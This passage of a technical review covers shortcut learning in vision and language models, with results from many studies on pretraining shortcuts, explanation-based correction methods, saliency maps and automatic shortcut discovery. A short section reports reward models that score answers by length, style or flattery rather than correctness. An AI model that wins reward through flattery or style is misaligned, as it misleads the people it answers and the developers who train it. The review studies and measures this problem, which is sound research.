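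An encoder may carry information about the camera without relying on it, so the researchers also measured how much the traces interfere with recognition. They classified each test picture by its most similar reference pictures. In one condition, the reference pictures from the right category had the same JPEG settings as the test picture and the others had different settings. In the other condition, they reversed this. An encoder unaffected by compression would score the same in both conditions.

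To find out whether pretraining causes the sensitivity, they recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each category a combination and varied the probability that a picture got its category's combination, from 0 to 100%. As the correlation between category and compression grew, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures became more sensitive to compression. With strong correlations, it also recognised ordinary pictures less well. Sensitivity to resizing grew too, although resizing was not linked to the categories.

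The researchers repeated the test with captions instead of labels, training CLIP-style models from scratch on three sets of 6.4 million web images. The association between camera settings and caption topics in the three sets was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Camera traces interfered most with recognition in the models trained on the set with the strongest association.

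This is good causal evidence that pretraining can create a shortcut, but the harm under natural conditions looks modest. The two conditions differed by 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing in a ResNet-50 trained on artificially generated pictures, a model that Stojnić and colleagues describe as comparable to one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The test is also close to a worst case, because it makes the traces conflict directly with the category.

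### Pretraining without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that models can learn shortcuts during pretraining without labels, even though there are no labels for features to correlate with. (The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) They used a method that traces the similarity between two images' representations back to pairs of regions in the images.

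CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a written logo in the corner. Text in a picture often helps to match it with its caption, so the training objective rewards using that text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching two altered crops of the same picture, represented photographs of people holding fish as similar because of the people. A person in the middle of the picture is usually enough to match the crops, so training does little to make these models represent the fish.

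The researchers then trained linear classifiers on each model's features and changed the test pictures. For trucks, they added a logo to every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the categories.

| Pretraining | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
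| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised, with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

All four models used the same ResNet-50 architecture, so their different weaknesses probably come from pretraining. The models are older, and the drops are mostly small.

Their medical example is more dramatic but harder to interpret. A classifier for COVID-19, built on a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but only 75.2% on X-rays from one of its two sources. On those X-rays, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images (40%) from patients without the disease. All the COVID-19 cases came from that source, while most of the other training images came from elsewhere. A rule based only on the source would have classified 94% of the training images correctly, so the classifier could have learned the shortcut from its training data even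 with perfect pretraining.

### Multimodal language models

Models that answer questions about pictures combine an image encoder with a large language model. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed an automatic way to find their shortcuts:

1. GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly each suggested cue is present.
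3. The model answers whether it sees the object, in the photographs with the highest and the lowest scores for the cue.
4. The cue with the largest difference in accuracy counts as the shortcut feature for that object.

The table gives recognition rates, averaged over 100 ImageNet categories and the categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
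|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.4% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 97.0% | 83.3% | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 67.6% |

The cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. On COCO pictures without the object, Qwen3.5 reported it in 6.8% of cases when the cue was present and 0.3% when it was absent. Warning a model about the specific cue didn't help. On a set of difficult ImageNet pictures, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap was 6.2 points without the warning and 8.1 with it.

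These figures measure reliance imperfectly. Choosing the cue with the largest gap inflates the gap, although Hosseini and colleagues found gaps larger than a random baseline. Photographs without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object that comparing pictures in which a cue happens to be present or absent measures correlation, not the cue's causal contribution. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, so the two Qwen rows can't show whether reliance on shortcuts is declining. None of the models was among the strongest of its time.

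### Classifiers built on language models

Ravuru and Srivastava ran a causal test for shortcuts in text classifiers. They used a language model to propose surface patterns that might predict the label in MultiNLI, such as negation words, and kept the patterns that did. They then had a language model edit each pattern out without changing the relationship between the two sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly, they counted the pattern as a shortcut. After training on the same data, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, relied on six, so better pretraining removed some of the shortcuts but not most of them.

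*Reward models* are another kind of classifier built on language models. Developers use them to train chatbots. A reward model gives an answer a score $r$ that should predict how much people would like it, and it learns from pairs in which a person preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the same prompt $x$. The usual loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss from the earlier discussion of gradient starvation, with the difference between two scores in place of $yf$. If people tend to prefer longer or more agreeable answers, length and flattery can become shortcut features. Once these features separate most pairs, little gradient remains for learning what makes an answer correct.

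*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compared 13 reward models on RM-Bench, a test that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The more elaborate style belongs to the better answer in easy pairs and to the worse answer in hard pairs. Ten of the 13 models scored below 50% on the hard pairs, worse than guessing, so modern pretraining hadn't prevented them from using style as a shortcut. One based on Qwen2, for example, scored 90.7% on easy pairs and 34.5% on hard ones.

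The PRISM method has GPT-4o or a simple program rate each answer for features such as length, tone and flattery. Training then penalises correlation between these ratings and the reward. On RM-Bench, the resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but the model reached only 46.9% on the hard pairs. It may have relied on some aspect of style that the ratings missed. PRISM also penalises correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which is odd because helpfulness is surely part of what a reward model should measure.

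### Inherited or learned

A classifier can inherit a shortcut from pretraining or learn it during fine-tuning, the further training on its own task. Suppose a pretrained encoder turns each image into two numbers, a core feature $y$ and a shortcut feature $3y$. The shortcut feature's larger scale does no harm until someone fits a classifier to data in which the two features always agree. Adding a single exception, $(y, -3y)$, makes the max-margin classifier ignore the shortcut, as shown earlier. If pretraining has discarded the core feature, however, the encoder gives $(0, 3y)$ and no last layer can recover the core feature.

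Testing the pretrained model before fine-tuning can show whether a shortcut came from pretraining or fine-tuning. If a zero-shot classifier relies on a shortcut on CounterAnimal, it must have learned it in pretraining. For encoders without a zero-shot mode, researchers can freeze the features and fit a last layer on balanced data. Izmailov and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 68.8% for the same network after standard training on Waterbirds. The pretrained features were already good enough, so the network learned most of the shortcut during fine-tuning.

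Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on image-encoder features and found an average gap of about 6 points between pictures with and without the cue, similar to the gap for the whole Qwen2-VL model. They conclude that the bias is already in the encoder. But the classifiers may have learned part of it from their own training pictures, since the gap changed with the mix of pictures in that training set.

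Another experiment keeps the pretrained model and adds a new shortcut to the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues put nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with each kind linked to one colour in 80% of the training pictures. CLIP models fine-tuned on these pictures with captions were no more robust to a change of colours than models fine-tuned with ordinary labels. Broad pretraining didn't protect CLIP from a correlation in its new training data. Stojnić and colleagues instead kept the task fixed and changed the pretraining data in their experiment with camera settings.

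A shortcut's origin affects where a repair is most useful. Before training any truck classifier, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP's early layers that responded most to writing. Accuracy on trucks with an added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and the same repaired encoder could serve other tasks. If a shortcut is learned in fine-tuning instead, each new classifier needs its own correction.

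## Whether corrected explanations mean corrected reasoning

Most methods of explanatory interactive learning penalise a network when its attribution map highlights the wrong region. The network can lower the penalty by ignoring that region, but it can also improve the map while still relying on the shortcut. In the plant-disease study, accuracy on leaves with replaced backgrounds showed that at least part of the change in the maps reflected a change in how the network made decisions. Many studies lack such a test and report only the maps and the accuracy, and one can improve without the other.

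### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues tested RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP, HINT and CAIPI under the same conditions. They used Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothes, as well as ISIC19, a set of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions in which some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. In place of human feedback, they used masks based on the known positions of the squares and patches.

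On the digits, standard training reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for a network trained without the grey squares. RRR also reached 98.8%, and the other methods scored between 96.6% and 99.1%. On the clothes, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, but HINT stayed at 58.2%, perhaps because rewarding a network for using the right region doesn't stop it from using the wrong one.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. For the five methods with a penalty or reward term, the researchers chose the term's weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test images, where the squares no longer indicate the class. Someone who only has data with the shortcut can't choose $\lambda$ this way.

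To measure the explanations, Friedrich and colleagues defined a *wrong-reason score*. Let $M_d$ be 1 for each pixel $d$ in the shortcut region and 0 elsewhere, and let $e_d$ be the pixel's attribution, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled to between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_d M_d\,\mathbf{1}[e_d>\alpha]}{\sum_d M_d},$$

where the threshold $\alpha$ is the average attribution over the test set's maps. The squares have 16 pixels, so a score of 31% means that about five of them have above-average attribution.

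Each method mainly improved the maps of the explainer it trained with, which Friedrich and colleagues call overfitting to the explainer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) tested a possible remedy, penalising several explainers at once, by adding their penalties together. The table gives wrong-reason scores and accuracy on the digits. None of the methods trained on *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the image.

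| Penalised explainers | Input gradients | GradCAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 59.8% | 78.9% |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 98.8% |
| GradCAM (RRR-G) | 11.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Input gradients and GradCAM | 0.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 29.6% | 98.1% |
| Input gradients, GradCAM and influence functions | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 98.3% |

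Combining explainers removed most of the overfitting and hardly changed accuracy. LIME's score stayed near 30%, which could mean that the network still used the squares a little or that LIME highlights them whether or not the network uses them. The LIME score of a network trained without the squares would help distinguish these possibilities, but the comparison doesn't include such a network.

### Better maps without better accuracy

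On ISIC19, no method improved accuracy. The next table compares two test sets with the same malignant lesions. The benign lesions have patches in one set but not in the other. The last three columns give wrong-reason scores for the patches.

| Method | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4% | 93.0% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
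| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR-G | 88.4% | 92.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| HINT | 87.7% | 92.8% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| CAIPI | 87.5% | 92.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

Attribution to the patches fell in most cases, and Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success for XIL. But under RRR-G, the GradCAM score fell almost to zero while the accuracy gap between the two test sets narrowed only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. With RRR, the gap grew to 6.1 points. The researchers conclude from these gaps that the networks still used the patches to some extent.

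The gap may have another cause. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) points out that the photographs with patches tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

Overall accuracy can also hide a real change. When Heo and colleagues applied RRR to skin lesions with a smaller network, accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant ones fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, so the average over the two classes changed little. The overall figures for ISIC19 could hide a similar trade-off.

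### Corrections with the wrong masks

If a correction works because of what the person marked, marking something else shouldn't help. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with *arbitrary* masks, which covered a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the digit and the square. They also tested *incomplete* masks, which covered only half of the correct area. The table gives the change in accuracy from standard training, in percentage points.

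| Method | Digits, correct | Digits, incomplete | Digits, arbitrary | Clothes, correct | Clothes, incomplete | Clothes, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
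| CAIPI | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

RRR and CAIPI pass this check. CDEP fails it because an arbitrary mask helped almost as much as a correct one on the digits. Its improvement is therefore no evidence that the network learned what the masks were meant to teach. RBR's result on the digits with arbitrary masks varied by about 40 points between runs, so training probably collapsed in some of them.

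Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete feedback as nearly as good as correct feedback. On the digits, that holds for RRR, but RRR-G lost about half of its gain and CAIPI about two thirds. CAIPI's altered copies still contained half of the square, so the shortcut remained available. HINT's jump on the clothes with incomplete masks is odd and may reflect its unstable training.

RRR needed only a few dozen correct masks for the 60,000 training images, while CAIPI needed considerably more. In another test, the researchers trained a network normally for 50 passes before turning on the corrections. Accuracy recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR.

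HINT had already failed a similar check on the task it was designed for, answering questions about photographs. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained it with the human importance maps, with inverted maps that gave the highest scores to the least relevant regions, and with random scores. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, 48.0% and 48.1%, respectively. A related method, Self-Critical Reasoning, showed the same pattern. The versions of HINT also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

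Shrestha and colleagues' explanation is that the benchmark's common answers change between training and test, so anything that weakens a model's fit to the training answers can raise test accuracy. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same, it lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

They tested the explanation by replacing the importance maps with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero:

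$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0)$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted scores, $a$ marks the correct answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Using the penalty on a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy to 48.9%, slightly above HINT's.

The human maps improved HINT's explanations, but this improvement made no difference to its accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true for 29.8% of HINT's correct answers with the human maps, a higher share than with irrelevant or random maps.

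This is strong evidence against HINT's original claim, but it doesn't refute explanation-based correction in general, because RRR's gains on the digits and clothes depended on marking the right place.

### When a zero gradient is not enough

RRR penalises the gradient at the training images, but the gradient only describes what happens when a pixel changes slightly. Suppose a shortcut feature $x_2$ is always −1 or 1 in training, and a network computes the score

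$$f(x)=\frac{3x_2-x_2^3}{2}.$$

The score's slope with respect to the shortcut feature $x_2$ is $\frac{3}{2}(1-x_2^2)$, which is zero at both −1 and 1, so a penalty on this slope is zero for every training image. Yet the score equals $x_2$ at both values, so the classifier uses only the shortcut. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so it can't use the shortcut without being penalized, which is why the penalty worked in the earlier two-input example.

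Heo and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a way of fitting smooth functions to data, to analyse the problem. They showed that fixing the slope at zero on the training points makes the function insensitive to the shortcut only if the function is very smooth overall. But forcing a network to be that smooth can make it worse at using the core feature.

Integrated gradients would reveal the problem in the example network, because the average slope between a reference value of 0 and the input value of 1 is 1. On Decoy MNIST, RRR also brought the integrated-gradients score down to zero, so the network there doesn't seem to have this problem.

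Heo and colleagues instead use the mask without an explainer. They change the masked pixels during training and require the network to give the right answer even for the most harmful change:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

The mask $m_n$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels, $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. One version, PGD-Ex, searches for the most harmful change by taking gradient steps.

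The search is harder with many irrelevant pixels. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler version that adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs. Suppose $D$ irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and the core feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. A linear model trained this way gives the core feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. If $K$ is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input and 0.09 with a hundred.

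They compared the methods on four tasks. In the first, each picture had a digit in one half and an easy, misleading cue in the other. This makes the task harder than the usual Decoy MNIST. The table covers the first three tasks. It shows worst-class accuracy for the digit and plant disease tasks and worst-group accuracy for the skin lesion task.

| Method | Digits | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
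|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| RRR and PGD-Ex | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The fourth task used photographs from six ImageNet categories. The researchers compared how strongly a network reacts to noise in the relevant and irrelevant regions, using a score that is higher when the network depends less on the irrelevant ones. The score was 47.9 with standard training, 52.5 with RRR, 58.7 with PGD-Ex and 65.0 with both. Average accuracy was 96.4% with standard training and fell most with RRR alone, to 88.3%. It was 93.8% with PGD-Ex and 94.6% with both.

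The network's gradients on the digits suggest why the combination worked so well on that task. RRR shrank the gradients in both halves of the image. The gradient in the misleading half was tiny (0.0023), but still about 26% as large as the gradient in the half with the digit. With a robustness method related to PGD-Ex, the gradient in the misleading half was much larger (6.7), but only about 5% as large as the gradient in the other half. A low attribution value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much attribution the core feature gets.

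### Penalties that suppress the core feature

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied this kind of unintended harm in general-purpose penalties on a model's weights, but didn't test XIL methods. Their model receives named core features, unnamed core features and shortcut features. The penalties can't distinguish unnamed core features from shortcuts.

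Suppose a core feature and a shortcut feature are identical in the training data, and their weights must sum to 1. A penalty on squared weights (L2) gives each a weight of 0.5, so it weakens the core feature as much as the shortcut. A penalty on absolute weights (L1) can even favor the shortcut. If the label is the sum of two core features and the shortcut feature equals that sum, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for using the core features but only 1 for using the shortcut.

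In experiments with artificial data, the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the named core features. When it also correlated with unnamed core features, the L1 penalty shifted the weight onto the shortcut. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse.

One penalty still worked on the artificial data. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to the feature's estimated causal effect on the label, which the experimenters set to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. The shortcut therefore received a penalty a thousand times as strong. A person who masks the grey square gives RRR much the same information. The results of Hong and colleagues therefore support identifying the shortcut before penalising it, but they become a problem for XIL when the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels.

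### The right region with the wrong feature

Differences between hospitals can affect a whole chest X-ray, including the lungs. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used such images to test whether better saliency maps go with better generalisation.

The first experiment used artificial pictures in which a network had to tell one cross from two. The position of a small box indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. Networks whose explanation maps shifted from highlighting the box to highlighting the crosses also generalised better.

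The X-ray results were less clear. In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one source and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these shares. In the second, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the test set again reversed the pattern. Besides RRR, the researchers tried a similar gradient penalty called GradMask, and ActDiff, which penalises differences between the network's internal representations of an image and of a copy with the pixels outside the relevant region shuffled. They also trained a network only on the shuffled copies.

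The table gives the AUC and the overlap between the relevant region and the pixels with the highest integrated gradients, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
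| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Standard training, no spurious correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC of the corrected networks and the lowest overlap, so a bad map doesn't prove that a network generalises badly. On the heart task, ActDiff had higher overlap than the network trained without the spurious correlation, but its AUC was 0.20 lower, so a good map doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. RRR's results are less informative because it failed to change the maps.

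Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can't remove a shortcut inside the region it marks as relevant, so a network can attend to the heart and still identify the hospital from the image's contrast there. Penalising several explainers wouldn't solve this, because all their maps would highlight the heart. The researchers also caution that their samples were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large.

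### Noticing a shortcut nobody suspects

A person can only correct a shortcut after noticing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations make shortcuts noticeable. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the mark to images that each network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as reliant on the mark if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and served as a comparison if under 10% did.

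The attribution maps often highlighted a tag that the network didn't use. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For input gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the comparison network, which ignored it. On the dog images, the similarity was higher for the network that ignored the tag, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. For blurred backgrounds, none of the attribution methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blur.

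When the test images had no tag, the maps could not show that the network relied on one. This is harder than the usual XIL loop, in which a person looks at training images that contain the shortcut. Researchers found the agar in the plant study this way. Friedrich and colleagues also found a possible new shortcut this way, when the maps highlighted dark corners in the ISIC19 photographs after RRR had reduced attribution to the coloured patches.

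Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The median rating for the network that relied on a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not people had been warned. It fell to 2 only when people had been warned and saw concept-based explanations, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a named concept. Explanations made people more cautious, but usually not enough to reject the network.

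*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common measure for comparing different types of explainer on this task, and its full title suggests that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

### How well people give corrections

People may also give poor feedback because of what they have already seen a system do. Pesenti and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, people who first saw a system do well later relied on it too much and made more mistakes. In the other, correcting a system lowered people's trust in it, but the order of good and bad sessions had no effect. Participants in the first study couldn't correct the system's outputs, and the second study measured only participants' opinions.

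Their own two experiments, published in December 2025, used the face-finding task described earlier. In the first, 359 people each checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were in the right place. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

The researchers measured feedback by how much of the true face area the person's final box covered. Coverage averaged about 76% in all three groups. It varied far more with image difficulty, averaging 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. On hard images, the order of errors slightly affected how much people agreed with wrong boxes. Their boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 19% in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 24% in the other two.

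In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Feedback in the second session covered 78% of the face on average in every group, and agreement with the classifier didn't depend on the first session.

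These results suggest that order effects are a minor problem, at least for simple visual checks. But the faces were blurred photographs, the classifier was fictitious, and every participant knew that a face was the right thing to look for. The experiments don't show whether people can recognise a wrong reason, or whether their feedback would have improved a real network. Friedrich and colleagues' results with incomplete masks suggest that RRR could tolerate some inaccuracy, but those masks always covered a fixed half of the right area, and real mistakes could be less regular and do more harm.

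### Testing the reasoning directly

The most direct test is a label-preserving edit: change the shortcut feature and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues' check for reliance does this. If $x^{+s}$ is image $x$ with the shortcut feature added, and $j$ is the class associated with it, their *spurious score* is

$$P\big[f(x^{+s})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big].$$

For skin lesions, this would mean pasting coloured patches next to lesions that the network classifies as malignant and counting how many predictions switch to benign. The score would be as high as before if the correction had changed only the maps. If the correction had removed the network's reliance on patches, the score would be close to zero, even if photographs with patches are easier to classify for other reasons.

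The test edits should differ from those used in training. PGD-Ex, for example, trains on small changes to the background, so a fair test might replace the agar under a leaf with agar from a photograph of the other class. The same test on a network corrected with arbitrary masks would show whether the improvement came from the person's feedback.

A low spurious score isn't enough, because a network that ignores the whole image would also have one. Changing the core feature should still change the prediction, and accuracy should hold up in every group. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a large drop can reveal that a method works by making the model fit the training data less well.

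Some shortcut features, such as the overall look of one hospital's X-rays, are hard to edit without affecting the evidence of disease. Researchers can instead reverse the correlation by choosing different patients for the test set, as Viviano and colleagues did, and compare the result with that of a network trained without the correlation.

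## Removing shortcuts that are unnamed or come in numbers

Researchers can check whether a network relies on coloured patches by pasting them next to skin lesions, but they would only think to do this if they already suspected the patches. Real datasets also contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of, often several at once. A method that finds shortcuts automatically would need more information than the training data, because the same data can fit two explanations that disagree about which feature is the shortcut.

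### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with handwritten digits in two colours. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pictures and its colour in 85%, and the two disagree with the label independently:

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
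| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

In one explanation, shape is the core feature and colour is the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. In the other, colour determines the label with 15% random errors, and shape only follows the label, matching it in 80% of cases in one half of the data and 70% in the other. Pooling the two halves gives exactly the proportions in the table under both explanations. A method that uses only pictures and labels must therefore learn the same thing in both cases, however many pictures it gets.

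The researchers built both datasets and tested several methods on new pictures where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. *Learning from Failure* gives more weight to examples that a biased network misclassifies. *EIIL* uses a standard network's outputs to split the data into environments, then looks for features that are equally reliable in each. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
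|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with the true halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Standard training relied on colour in both datasets. EIIL treats whatever the standard network relied on as the shortcut, so it worked on the dataset where colour was the shortcut but removed the core feature on the dataset where colour was that feature. Only the method that used information about which half each picture came from did well on both.

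Lin and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, another explanation with a different core feature fits equally well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a short proof for two features. The right answer for a picture of a waterbird on land is "waterbird" if the bird is the core feature, and the other class if the background is. A classifier's answer is therefore right under exactly one explanation. Its accuracies on such exceptions under the two explanations add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower.

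ZIN uses an additional variable recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, to split the data into environments. For this to work, the variable must provide no further information about the label once the core feature is known, and the relationship between each shortcut feature and the label must change with the variable.

On a CelebA task where the label was smiling and the shortcut feature was gender, ZIN received other facial annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. With one annotation, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with standard training. With seven, it was 67.3%. On satellite data, ZIN's accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% when it received location and 62.5% when it received climate, compared with 58.3% for standard training. Climate itself helps to predict the type of land cover, so it violates the first condition.

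Most discovery methods have no such variable and rely on an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

### Clustering attribution maps

*Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) is the method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the aeroplane classifier's use of image padding. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class. The researchers used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score.
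2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. A large gap between successive eigenvalues, which the method computes from the similarities, indicates how many distinct groups there are.
4. Have a person look at each group and judge whether the network is using a valid rule.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the last two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, the maps highlighted the source tag. This one shortcut had produced two groups because the tag's position differed.

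SpRAy assumes that different rules produce visibly different maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* illustrates this with a set of digits in which half the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. If all the zeros were red, the maps might form only one cluster, and a person would have to notice the fault without a second group for comparison.

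*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* made SpRAy easier to use on large datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, so that a person can see the clusters. But the person still has to decide which cluster is the shortcut. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* that SpRAy also doesn't turn its clusters into something that can correct the network. Their method compares a network's maps with those of two others, one that predicts a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and one trained on balanced data. They found that several spatial patterns of shortcut use can coexist in one dataset, but their method requires someone to choose the attribute first.

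*ExMap* forms groups without human involvement. It computes LRP maps for the validation images, clusters them, and combines each cluster with each class to form a group. These inferred groups replace group labels in last-layer retraining or Just Train Twice. With last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.1% and 86.9% for the same method with true group labels. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the network's internal features instead of its maps, reached 91.7% and 83.3%, so most of the gain came from clustering itself rather than from using the maps.

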